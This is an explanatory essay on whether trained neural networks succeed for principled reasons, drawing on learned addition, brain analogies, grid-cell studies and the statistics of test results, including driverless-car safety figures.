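# Do deep learning models work for principled reasons, and how can a learned solution be shown to work?

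## What counts as a learned solution working for a reason

Deep learning produces computer programs without anyone writing down the method. An engineer chooses a neural network, which is a large formula with adjustable numbers, and a collection of examples. A training procedure then adjusts the numbers until the formula gives good answers on the examples. The procedure that the trained network carries out is its learned solution. Learned solutions now translate languages, recognise objects in photographs, write software and prove theorems, but in most cases nobody can describe them.

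The calculations used to design a bridge also give the loads under which it should stand. Daniel Kunin, a deep learning theorist at Berkeley, observed in a 2026 interview with the AI company Imbue that a network's engineers design the training process, which then produces the network, so their choices affect the network only indirectly. Their design work doesn't produce an equivalent of the bridge's load calculation. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, draws a similar contrast between deep learning and the older sciences. The reliability of those sciences' technologies comes from principles that people understand as well as from a record of success, while deep learning has advanced mainly through large experiments and scores on standard tests.

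Perhaps learned solutions do work for reasons that people haven't stated yet. To judge that, we first need to decide what such a reason would look like, and grade-school addition is enough to show this.

### Networks and training

A network takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. A standard choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

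Without the nonlinear step, a hundred layers could compute no more than one layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. Two ReLU units are enough to detect a carry when adding two digits. If s is the sum of the digits, ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10) is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more.

The weights start at random values. During training, a single number called the loss measures how bad the network's answers on the examples are. Gradient descent lowers it step by step: calculus gives the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient), and the training program moves all the weights a little way downhill,

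new weights = old weights − η × gradient,

where η is a small step size. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of the whole process as the architecture (the shape of the formula), the data, the loss and the update rule. All of these are open to inspection, and a researcher can record every weight at every step. The obstacle to understanding, on their account, is the complexity of what the ingredients do together.

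Most language models are transformers, networks that read text as a sequence of tokens (words, fragments of words, single digits) and predict the next one. Their characteristic part is attention, a weighted lookup over the tokens so far. At each position, the network computes a relevance score for each of these tokens, turns the scores into fractions that add up to 1, and mixes information from the tokens in those proportions. The last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for every possible next token. The token with the highest logit is the network's most probable continuation.

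Attention is well suited to addition because adding two numbers means combining digits that sit far apart in the text. *Carrying over algorithm in transformers* (2024) gives this as the intuitive reason to expect a transformer to do at least part of the task. According to Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a researcher who runs a public contest for the smallest transformer that can add two ten-digit numbers, attention lines up the matching digits, the ordinary layers do the arithmetic within each column, and writing the answer one token at a time passes the carry along.

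A specification states exactly what a model must do and on which inputs. In the contest, the model must output the sum of any two whole numbers from 0 to 9,999,999,999. An input distribution gives the probability of each kind of input, which in the contest's main test is set by drawing pairs at random. To qualify, a transformer must correctly add at least 99% of 10,000 such pairs, out of the 10^20 that the specification covers.

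Generalisation is performing well on inputs that were not part of training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define it more narrowly as using regularities in the training data to solve a task on unseen data. The plainer definition is more useful here because it leaves open whether the success depends on regularities. Distribution shift is a change between the inputs a model receives in training or testing and those it receives in use. For example, it occurs when an adder trained and tested only on ten-digit numbers is given an eleven-digit number.

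### Two programs that add

In his 2007 parable *Artificial Addition*, the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a world where nobody understands arithmetic and pocket calculators look up sums in a giant table that experts typed in by hand. The table covers only numbers from zero to one hundred, so the calculator displays "Error: Outrange" when someone enters two hundred plus two hundred.

One calculator program stores the answers for all 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers and looks them up. Another adds the units, writes down the last digit of the total, carries 1 if the total reached 10, and repeats this in each column to the left until the digits run out. Both get all 8,100 sums right, so no further test on two-digit numbers could distinguish them. But only the carrying program can add 457 and 286 to get 743, because the table has no entry for that pair.

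The scores gave no hint of this. What does predict it is a description of each program together with a fact about numbers. Write a_i and b_i for the digits in column i, counting from 0 at the right, and c_i for the carry that comes in, with c_0 = 0. The carrying program picks a digit s_i and an outgoing carry c_(i+1) such that

a_i + b_i + c_i = s_i + 10 c_(i+1).

A carry of 0 or 1 is always enough, since no column can total more than 9 + 9 + 1 = 19. If we multiply the equation for each column i by 10^i and add the results, every carry except the last appears on both sides with the same power of ten and cancels. The last carry becomes the leading digit of the answer. This leaves the true sum equal to the number the program wrote. The argument doesn't depend on the number of columns, so it holds for numbers of any length, as long as the program has enough memory.

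*Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) takes from the neuroscientist David Marr a distinction between what a system does and why doing that suits its environment. The argument here needs both parts. It must describe how the program uses columns and carries, and explain why this gives correct sums, given how decimal notation works.

The description also has to be exact. Suppose a third program carries properly but always stops after two columns. It too scores 8,100 out of 8,100, but it answers 143 to 457 + 286. "It carries" is true of this program, but would lead us to expect 743. Trained networks can fail in a similar way. In *Explicitly Encoding Structural Symmetry is Key to Length Generalization in Arithmetic Tasks* (2024), a transformer's accuracy at addition dropped drastically when the length went from five digits to six. The transformer received each token's position in the sequence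 as a fixed label, which does not express that the same rule applies in every column. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023), the result depended on the order in which digits were written. With added markers to show which digits belong together, transformers that wrote numbers units first could handle longer chains of carries than any in their training, while those that wrote in the usual order failed completely.

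*You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) calls the general situation underspecification. The training data don't determine a single solution, so networks with equal scores can compute their answers in different ways and behave differently on new kinds of input.

Yudkowsky meant the parable as a warning that nobody would get general machine arithmetic, or machine intelligence, without first finding the missing insight. *The world where LLMs are possible*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the parable has aged badly, because one approach it mocked was having machines learn the relations between concepts from text, and training on enormous amounts of text worked. The objection seems right about building things, but training an adder does not reveal whether it uses a lookup table, a carrying program, or some mixture of the two.

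### Whether it works, why it works, and why training found it

People who ask whether a network "really works" may want to know whether it works and on which inputs, why it works, or why training arrived at it. In 1963 the ethologist Niko Tinbergen separated similar questions about animal behaviour: what mechanism causes it, how it develops over the animal's life, what function it serves, and how it evolved. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies this scheme to machines, with training in place of development.

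A network's accuracy may not reveal how it reaches its answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small networks to read a string of zeros and ones and track whether the number of ones so far was even or odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then looked for the smallest set of internal units that carried this running answer by transplanting the units' activity from one input to another and checking whether the output changed to match. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. A perfect score was therefore compatible with several internal arrangements, though this does not show that the networks would fail on different inputs.

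An explanation of why a network works, for its part, need not involve training. Papailiopoulos's contest accepts transformers whose weights a person has worked out by hand, as proof that the architecture can represent addition at all. The smallest on the leaderboard has 10 distinct parameters and the smallest trained one has 62, and both score 100%. Anyone who follows the construction of the hand-set network knows why it adds, and has learned nothing about whether gradient descent would ever find it. (The gap between 10 and 62 reflects what contestants have managed so far, so it is no measure of what training can reach.)

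A good enough account of why a network works establishes which inputs it works on, as the carrying proof did, and can identify failures that an average hides. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, describe an earlier one-layer network with 99% accuracy that computed each column's carry from that column's two digits alone. It answered 901 to 555 + 446 because the 5 and 4 in the tens column add up to only 9, so it missed the carry into the hundreds that results from adding the units carry.

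Researchers can also try to explain why training succeeds without knowing what any particular network computes. Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, ask why networks that classify photographs generalise. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness, with sharp jumps at the edges of objects, and the same statistical pattern recurs at every scale. They conjecture that gradient descent favours functions whose smoothness matches this pattern. They treat how a particular network gets from a picture to the label "dog" as a separate question, and allow that the features it uses may not translate into human concepts.

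### Three tests for a principled reason

A principled reason for a learned solution's success is an argument that passes three tests:

1. It cites facts about the task, the data, the training or the weights, and predicts success from them.
2. It would stand if nothing similar had ever existed.
3. It marks where success should end.

Facts about the network alone rarely explain why a learned solution works. Simon and colleagues point to the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no single learning strategy can generalise on arbitrary data, so deep learning must exploit features that its successful applications share. Batterman and Woodward make the same point with an experiment in which networks that generalise on real data can also memorise randomly labelled examples, but then fail on new ones. The architecture and its built-in biases are the same in both cases, so the difference must come from the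 data.

An argument that must stand on its own cannot rest on the claim that networks work because brains do, or on a model's track record. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a model known only by its record to an oracle. One may believe an oracle because its earlier pronouncements came true, but those grounds lie outside the prediction itself. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want grounds that lie in the model's internal workings. Experience still matters, since it is how anyone learns what photographs are like. A long record can be excellent evidence that a model works, but it doesn't explain why, so it leaves open how far that success will extend.

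Batterman and Woodward's argument implies that networks should do less well on data that lacks the structure of images. They cite spreadsheet-like tables, where methods based on decision trees do better. This is real but modest support for the argument, since the weakness on tables was already known and the argument does not predict how large it is.

Even the table program passes all three tests. Its entries are correct, its lookup finds the right entry, and it should stop working past 99. So a principled reason need not be deep or apply widely. The claim "This calculator has never been wrong" fails the tests even when it is about the carrying program.

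Nothing guarantees that every successful network has such a reason behind it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that some models memorise answers or rely on bags of faulty rules of thumb. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes a case for optimism based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's idea that an outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has some reason. A trained network's loss is too far below a random network's to be luck, so some structure in the weights should explain it. The argument is informal, and the centre reports that not all other researchers share the intuition. Even if the argument holds, people may not be able to follow the reason, and the centre is looking for explanations that a computer can use.

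The arguments that people actually offer for trusting a network start from quite different premises:

| Kind of evidence | What it takes as given | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Analogy | Something similar, such as a brain or an earlier model, succeeds | This model will probably succeed too |
| Tests | The model's answers on examples that training never used | An estimate of its error rate on inputs from the same distribution |
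| Generalisation bounds | Performance on the training data, the number of examples, and a measure of how flexible or complex the model is | A limit on how much worse the model does on new inputs from the same distribution |
| Theory of training | The architecture, the update rule and the structure of the data | Which kinds of solution training tends to reach, and on what data they generalise |
| Formal verification | The exact weights and a specification | A proof that the network meets the specification on every input in a stated set |
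| Mechanistic explanation | The weights, and experiments on the network's internal activity | An account of the procedure, which predicts behaviour on untried inputs |

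## The argument that neural networks work because they resemble the brain

The oldest reason for expecting a neural network to work is that brains do. Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Brains consist of many simple units working in parallel, and they learn by changing the strength of the connections between units.
2. Brains are intelligent.
3. This network has the same features.
4. Therefore this network will be intelligent.

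The fourth line does not follow from the first three. The argument also needs the premise that these features alone make brains intelligent. Cronin (2014) writes in *It works like the brain. So?* that there are many ways to be like the brain, "but only a fraction of these will prove important".

The missing premise is false when the list of features is this short. Earthworms also have neurons, and the networks that memorised random labels in Batterman and Woodward's example had all these features but failed on new pictures.

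A longer list makes the premise easier to believe, since a machine that reproduced a human brain down to its chemistry would presumably think. But no artificial network has everything on that list. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) describes some of what these networks leave out, such as chemicals that alter the behaviour of brain regions over seconds or minutes. Matching the complexity of a single neuron takes a deep network of five to eight layers. The argument therefore fails with either list, because the short one makes the missing premise false and the long one makes line 3 false.

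A related argument is stronger. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI eventually to do everything people can because "the brain is a biological computer". The Star's *The human brain doesn’t learn, think or recall like an AI* (2025) quotes this remark critically. If he is right about the brain, some computation produces human abilities, and a machine could in principle carry it out. This is a reason to think that AI could match human abilities, but not that any particular network already does.

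### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Yudkowsky, who also wrote the calculator parable, attacked the argument in two 2008 blog posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes* and *Failure by Analogy*. He wrote that a computer chip adds because its designer understood addition well enough to prove that the transistors would perform it, not because the chip's beads of solder look like the beads of an abacus. The proof would hold even if nobody had ever made an abacus.

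Yudkowsky's other example is aircraft. The Wright brothers studied birds, but he is fairly confident that their final calculations did not involve birds. If someone who had never seen a bird asked why the machine had wings, the brothers could have answered that moving wings push air downward, which holds the plane up. Yudkowsky wanted AI designers to likewise be able to explain, to someone who has never heard of a brain, what intelligence is and why their design will produce it. Counting the brain's synaptic signals per second and buying a computer of equal speed does not provide that explanation.

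He also suggested asking how shocked we could justifiably be if a prediction failed. Astronomers could justifiably be shocked to find Mercury in the orbit of Mars, because they have confirmed the theory behind their prediction to many decimal places. Someone who expected house prices to rise only because they had risen for twenty years would have no such justification. The argument from the brain is like the house price prediction, and we learn little when it fails. An engineer whose adding circuit outputs 5 for 2 + 2 can look for the faulty step, but if a brain-like network turns out not to be intelligent, the only step to question is the decision to trust the resemblance.

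The economist Robin Hanson replied in comments on the posts that a similarity may look superficial to one person but structural to another who knows the right abstractions. He thought it would be foolish to ignore similar cases or to expect too much of them. Other commenters defended analogy as a source of guesses that people must then check by other means. Yudkowsky had already accepted something close to this for mathematics, where an analogy can suggest a theorem that the mathematician can then prove.

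One commenter argued from Occam's razor that if two things share one property, the hypothesis that they share all of a hundred is simpler than any particular list of matches and mismatches. Others answered that there are far more ways to differ than to match, so a complete match can be the most likely single hypothesis and still be very unlikely.

Much of this disagreement is about how strong the evidence is. By Bayes' rule, learning that a system has feature A changes the odds that it is intelligent as follows:

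new odds = old odds × P(A if intelligent) / P(A if not intelligent).

Intelligent animals all have networks of neurons, so the top of the fraction is close to 1. The bottom is tiny if the unintelligent things in the comparison are rocks, and large if they are worms. A resemblance to the brain can therefore justify trying neural networks, as Hanson's side would argue, but it doesn't justify a fixed amount of confidence, since a person who wants a strong result can choose rocks. Yudkowsky had complained about this freedom to pick a convenient comparison class.

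Some fifteen years later, as language models were succeeding, readers criticized the posts more harshly, saying they had wrongly dismissed neural networks. Yudkowsky had compared expecting a neural network to think with building a computer in the shape of a little person and expecting it to walk. He added that the network would not work unless it was as similar to human brains as they are to each other. His critics replied that planes fly even though they resemble birds much less than birds resemble one another. His defenders answered that he had used the plane example himself. They read him as rejecting only the inference that a network will work because it resembles the brain, and argued that someone can believe networks will work while thinking that most people believe it for bad reasons.

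The defenders are right about the inference, but the demand for near-identity with the brain, taken literally, goes further, and language models have shown it to be wrong. One critic offered the hot-air balloon as an example of building something without understanding it. The Montgolfier brothers believed that smoke lifted their balloon, when it was heat. The balloon flew anyway, but their theory would have misled them about which fuel to burn. People can be right that something will fly without knowing why it flies or what conditions would make it stop.

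### What biology supplied

Neural networks were partly inspired by neuroscience. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described the neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and showed how networks of such devices could calculate. In 1949, the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that use strengthens the connections between neurons. Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron of 1958 was a machine that learned by adjusting a weight on each connection according to whether its predictions were right.

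But descent from a model of the brain is a poor guide to what a machine will do. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that John von Neumann's 1945 report on the architecture of digital computers cited only one work, a founding paper of computational neuroscience. Pocket calculators share that ancestry, and it gives us no reason to expect them to think.

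The brain's influence on neural networks is clearest in vision. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual system of cats passes signals through layers of neurons that respond to increasingly complex details. Kunihiko Fukushima used this idea in his 1980 neocognitron, which alternated layers that detect a pattern with layers that tolerate small shifts in its position. Convolutional networks, which descend from the neocognitron, apply the same small set of weights to every patch of a picture.

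Although biology inspired this design, it passes Yudkowsky's test because we can explain why it works without referring to biology. An ear is still an ear wherever it appears in a photograph, so a detector that works in one place should work in all of them. Using the same weights everywhere also means there are fewer to learn.

Backpropagation, which made it practical to train deep networks, had no direct basis in neuroscience, according to Quanta Magazine. It computes the gradient for every weight by working backwards from the last layer with the chain rule of calculus. The Transmitter describes attention-based transformers as notably unlike brains because they lack internal dynamics and cannot tell time. Their training also differs from how a child learns. GPT-2, an early language model, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text from more than 8 million documents. The features that networks share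 with brains may still contribute to the success of language models, but these differences make it hard to attribute that success to resemblance to the brain.

### When success explains the resemblance

Trained networks nevertheless turned out to resemble brains in a way that nobody had designed and that their training did not require. Researchers trained convolutional networks only to label photographs, and found that the networks' internal activity predicted how neurons in a monkey's visual system respond to new pictures. The predictions extended to the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing whose responses researchers had long struggled to describe. Katharina Dobs, a psychologist at Justus Liebig University Giessen, told The Transmitter that the degree of similarity was astonishing.

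Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, explain the likeness by the difficulty of the task. They call task A harder than task B if every system that solves A can also solve B. In symbols, if S(A) and S(B) are the sets of systems that solve each task, then

S(A) ⊆ S(B).

The harder task therefore has no more solutions than the easier one, and usually fewer. Cao and Yamins call this the contravariance principle, because the number of solutions shrinks as the difficulty grows. Many different networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, but far fewer could sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, into 1,000 categories. A network that succeeds at the harder task is thus more likely to share mechanisms with a primate's visual system, which also recognises objects in natural scenes.

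They compare this with convergent evolution. Several lineages of animals evolved fins separately, because the same shapes work well in water. On this account, the network and the brain end up alike because both solve a hard problem that permits few kinds of solution. The resemblance is therefore a result of the network's success, whereas the original argument treated it as the cause.

Cao and Yamins also argue that if the network shared nothing important with the brain, its inner layers could have predicted complicated neural responses only by luck, which would be a kind of miracle. They support this with controls in which untrained networks, shallower networks and layers matched to the wrong brain area all predicted the responses less well.

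The principle is a tautology, as Cao and Yamins acknowledge, and it is not enough to establish convergence, because a set of solutions can shrink without its members becoming more alike. Suppose ten designs solve an easy task and a harder version rules out eight of them. The remaining two could still be the most different pair of the ten. Cao and Yamins call their strategy a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also accept that a feature of the brain may be an accident of evolutionary history, in which case there is no reason to expect a network to share it.

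A repaired version of the analogy might start with a network that already performs a hard task well. The argument would be that hard tasks have few kinds of solution, so the network's solution probably resembles the brain's and may therefore share its reliability on untested inputs. An engineer couldn't use this argument to predict that a network will succeed, because it assumes the network already performs well. It also needs evidence that the two solutions are similar in the ways that matter for reliability.

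### Fitting the world without finding its rules

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, also connect brains and networks through the problems they solve, but expect to find less design in either. A cubic millimetre of human cortex contains about 300 million adjustable connections. In their view, the brain tunes these connections much as gradient descent tunes a network's weights and natural selection shapes organisms, through a blind process that improves the fit to the world without discovering the rules behind it.

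Such a system generalises by interpolation, which means working out the answer for a new input from the examples around it. For example, a flexible model trained on points from a parabola between 0 and 10 can fit them closely and do well at 4.5, but go badly wrong at 20. A model that has found the parabola's formula is right at both, provided the formula still holds at 20. Hasson and colleagues argue that with enough data this difference matters less than textbooks suggest, because dense sampling of real life leaves few inputs outside the sampled range.

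Hasson and colleagues' main example is FaceNet, a face-recognition network. It turns a photograph, given as 145,200 numbers, into a point described by 128. Training moves the points for photographs of the same person closer together and those for different people further apart. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, FaceNet could identify people who were not in the training set, with 95% to 99% accuracy on common tests. Hasson and colleagues expect it to do worse on East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones, just as people who grow up seeing mainly one group do worse on the faces of others. They add that humans are experts only on the 5,000 or so faces they know.

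Direct fit has the advantage of explaining a network's success without appealing to the brain. It attributes success to the density and variety of the training data, and implies that success ends at the edge of the region they cover. But that edge is hard to find. With 145,200 numbers per picture, no two photographs are close in every respect, so it is hard to tell beforehand whether a new one lies between the old ones in the respects that matter. Interpolation also doesn't obviously explain the transformers that handled longer chains of carries than any in their training. Hasson and colleagues themselves think direct fit is not enough for some higher-level thinking.

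The two accounts lead to different expectations about the inside of a network. Cao and Yamins hope to match its working parts to those of the brain, while Hasson and colleagues warn that order found inside a network may mostly reflect order in the world. For example, any system that has fitted enough faces will arrange them according to how faces vary, so two systems could share that arrangement but compute it differently.

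### How researchers measure likeness

Researchers mostly compare a network with a brain in one of two ways. In the first, they show both the same pictures and use part of the recordings to fit a linear formula,

predicted firing of a neuron = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where the a's are the activities of the network's units and the w's and b are fitted numbers. They then test the formula on the remaining recordings. Brain-Score, a public leaderboard for vision models, does this layer by layer after compressing the network's activity, and reports the result for the best layer. It draws on private data from dozens of experiments on brains and behaviour.

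The other method, representational similarity analysis, needs no matching of units to neurons. Grujičić, in *Deep convolutional neural networks are not mechanistic explanations of object recognition*, sets out the steps. Each picture produces a pattern of activity across a brain region. The researcher measures how far apart the patterns are for every pair of pictures, often as

distance = 1 − correlation between the two patterns,

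and enters the distances in a table. A layer of the network gets a table of its own, and the score is how well the two tables agree. If both place dogs near cats and far from houses, the score goes up.

Grujičić objects that the result depends on the choice of distance, and that nothing in the method settles the choice. Suppose three units respond to one picture with the activities 1, 2, 3 and to another with 2, 4, 6. The patterns are perfectly correlated, so the correlation distance above is zero, but the ordinary straight-line distance is √(1² + 2² + 3²), or about 3.7. A researcher who uses correlation assumes that the overall strength of a brain region's response carries no information about the object, while one who uses straight-line distance assumes that it does.

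The choice of similarity measure has changed a scientific conclusion. In a study of a brain area that responds to faces, researchers asked whether each neuron prefers one angle of the head or responds alike to mirror-image angles, such as 45° left and 45° right. When compared using correlation, the recordings supported a single preferred angle. When compared using straight-line distance, the same recordings did not distinguish between the two hypotheses. Even under the same measure, populations of neurons that respond to different things can produce the same table of similarities. A high score therefore shows that two systems group pictures alike, but not how either system does it.

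### Eleven thousand networks that learned to navigate

Researchers looked for a more specific likeness in grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex of the mammalian brain that fire whenever the animal reaches any corner of a regular triangular lattice covering the ground. Grid cells help the animal with path integration, which means tracking its position from its own speed and direction. Several groups had reported that networks trained on path integration develop grid cells too. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues explained mathematically, in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, why this happens when the units' activity cannot go below zero. It looked like a good case of one task producing the same solution in brains and networks.

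Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, tested this by training more than 11,000 networks. Each network received a starting point in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square and then a series of velocities, from which it had to calculate its position. An error below 10 centimetres counted as success. Nearly 90% of the networks succeeded, but only about 10% of those developed grid-like activity, according to the McGovern Institute's *Study urges caution when comparing neural networks to the brain* (2022). The 10% figure is generous, because it includes networks with just one grid-like unit and because the researchers had concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before.

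Whether grid cells appeared depended on how the network had to report its position. They did not appear when it gave x and y coordinates, or a distance and an angle. They required output units whose activity peaks at one spot and is inhibited in a ring around it. Real place cells, the neurons these units represent, have no such ring, and many of them respond at several places. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave the output units several response areas of varying size, the networks navigated as well as before, but the grid cells disappeared. Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, concluded that "postdiction" is weaker evidence than prediction. A network has so many adjustable parts that getting it to reproduce a known result is not very surprising.

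The finding set off a long dispute. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues contested the claim of fragility in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*, and Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) defended it in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*. Dorrell and Whittington (2026) review the field in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* They do not consider the need for special settings fatal, since the brain might have those settings, and are more troubled by the unrealistic place cells. They conclude that networks reliably learn grid cells when the task combines path integration with an accurate code for position and with biological limits, such as firing rates that are low and never negative.

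This is compatible with the finding by Schaeffer and colleagues, who also concluded that path integration alone does not constrain a network enough. It also fits contravariance, which predicts convergence only when the demands are strict. But path integration sounds hard, and thousands of networks learned it without developing grid cells. A researcher who sees a network succeed at a task that sounds hard therefore has no independent way of knowing whether the demands were strict enough.

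Even when a network develops grid cells, it may not navigate with them. Dorrell and Whittington report that in networks of the standard design, units with striped response patterns track movement along separate directions, and the network can still track its position without its grid cells. In animals, damage that disrupts grid cells impairs path integration, the ability to track position from one's own movement. Networks and animals therefore appear to use different mechanisms, although both have grid cells.

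Overall similarity scores had not revealed this. In earlier work, networks of this kind had predicted activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex almost as well as recordings from other mice did. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the linear formula accounts for much of this success. When a network's units vary in many independent ways, the formula has more signals to combine, whatever the network is computing. Among the designs they compared, those with more varied activity scored higher. They call this preliminary, though two other groups reported similar results for monkey vision and human hearing.

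### Better vision models have become less brain-like

If neural networks succeeded because they resemble the brain, or if success reliably made them resemble it, more accurate networks should be more brain-like. Vision models followed that pattern for some years, but *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that it had reversed, with more accurate models becoming less brain-like.

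On the Brain-Score benchmark, models matched the monkey inferior temporal cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%, where the best of them explained roughly half of the variation in the neurons' responses. More accurate models matched it less well. Because people submit models to Brain-Score under pseudonyms and may have built them in many different ways, Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison on hundreds of models from a standard library, using other monkey recordings, and found the same reversal. Of these models, 111 recognised objects about as accurately as people and four did better. One of those four, EVA-02 (2023), matched the monkey brain no better than MobileNetV3 (2019).

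In a third comparison, volunteers playing an online game marked the regions of a picture that they thought identified an object, and the researchers worked out which pixels most affected each network's decision. The network that matched the volunteers most closely had been trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. More accurate networks matched the volunteers less closely and made more use of features such as background texture.

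These results count against a simple reading of contravariance, that a network should become more like the brain as its performance improves. Cao and Yamins could reply that they expect solutions to differ where the tasks differ. Primate vision did not evolve to sort photographs from the internet, and the last few points of accuracy may depend on regularities that matter only in such collections. This reply is plausible, but if every divergence from the brain can be explained by a difference in the task, the principle predicts little until someone specifies beforehand which tasks are the same.

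Training can restore some of the networks' resemblance to the brain. When Linsley and colleagues rewarded networks for relying on the regions that people had marked, the networks also became better at predicting the responses of the monkey neurons. Networks can therefore learn more human-like strategies, but ordinary training for accuracy no longer produces them. Linsley and colleagues suggest that the unfamiliar strategies networks learn instead may be valuable in work such as analysing medical images, where a network doesn't have to copy human vision.

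## What test results can establish

Researchers can test a network that reads medical scans even if no radiologist would recognise its method. They keep some scans with known diagnoses out of training, run the trained network on them and count its mistakes. The count measures how well the network did on these held-out scans. Any conclusion about other scans needs a statistical argument, which depends on where the scans came from.

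### From a sample to a whole distribution

Let p be the network's true accuracy, meaning the probability that it answers correctly on an input drawn from the input distribution. A researcher draws n inputs and finds that the network gets a fraction p̂ of them right. Hoeffding's inequality, a theorem from 1963, limits the probability that the measured accuracy misses the true one by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

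To know the accuracy within one percentage point at 95% confidence, we set ε = 0.01 and make the right-hand side 0.05. Solving for n gives

n = ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 0.01²) = 3.689 / 0.0002,

or about 18,400 examples. Halving the margin to half a point quadruples the number, to about 74,000.

The formula has no term for the network or the number of possible inputs, so the same 18,400 examples are enough for an adder with 10 parameters or a language model with a trillion. This makes testing widely useful, but it also means a test score can't explain why a network succeeds. Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, a researcher at Google Brain, told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that held-out performance is a precise measure of generalisation but "essentially silent" as an explanation of it.

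The theorem requires the test inputs to be independent draws from the distribution. Many language model benchmarks break this rule by asking several questions about one passage. Suppose a test has 18,400 questions, ten to a passage, and a model that misreads a passage gets all ten wrong. The test then contains only 1,840 independent draws, and the margin of error grows from 1 point to about 3.2. If the answers within a passage are only partly correlated, with correlation r, the effective number of questions is

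n / (1 + (m − 1)r),

where m is the number of questions per passage. With r = 0.2, the 18,400 questions are worth about 6,600.

For the score to apply to later use, the new inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test set, and the test set must have played no part in shaping the network. The Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak told the magazine that real data sets don't fit the picture of samples from one well-defined population. In practice, then, the theorem's exact answer may apply to a different distribution from the one we care about.

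### Rare failures

When failures are rare, a different calculation is more useful. If a network fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. We can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives the rule of three:

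p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

An adder that gets all 10,000 random pairs right in Papailiopoulos's contest therefore has an error rate below about 3 in 10,000. It could still be wrong on up to about 3 × 10^16 of the 10^20 possible pairs, and those errors may have something in common. In 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,445, for example, a carry starts in the units column and runs through all nine others. This happens when the units digits total at least 10, as 45 of the 100 possible digit pairs do, and every other column totals exactly 9, as 10 of the 100 do. A random sum has this form with probability 0.45 × 0.1^9, or about one in 2.2 billion. A network could get every one of these sums wrong and still almost always score 100% on the test.

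Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it takes about 4.7 million. Partly because so many trials are needed, some researchers would like to estimate failure rates from a network's weights instead of sampling its answers.

### Driverless cars

Fatal crashes are rarer still. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, the figure that Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, used as their benchmark. They treated each mile as a trial with a probability R = 1 − 0.0000000109 of no death. The number of miles without a death needed to show, at 95% confidence, that driverless cars do at least as well is

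n = ln(1 − 0.95) / ln(R) ≈ 275 million.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. If the cars sometimes kill people and we want to know the rate within 20%, we need to observe (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths. At the human rate, that takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale.

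Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has since come close to the smaller number. Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The mileage doesn't settle the question about deaths, because the company's comparison counts them together with serious injuries. Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to treat fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At the 2013 rate, human driving would result in about three deaths over 271.3 million miles.

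The evidence on injuries is much stronger, because injuries are more common. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets, a reduction of 82%. Its cars had roughly 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance. By the formula above, a rate estimated from 180 events is accurate to within about 15%, so chance can't explain the gap.

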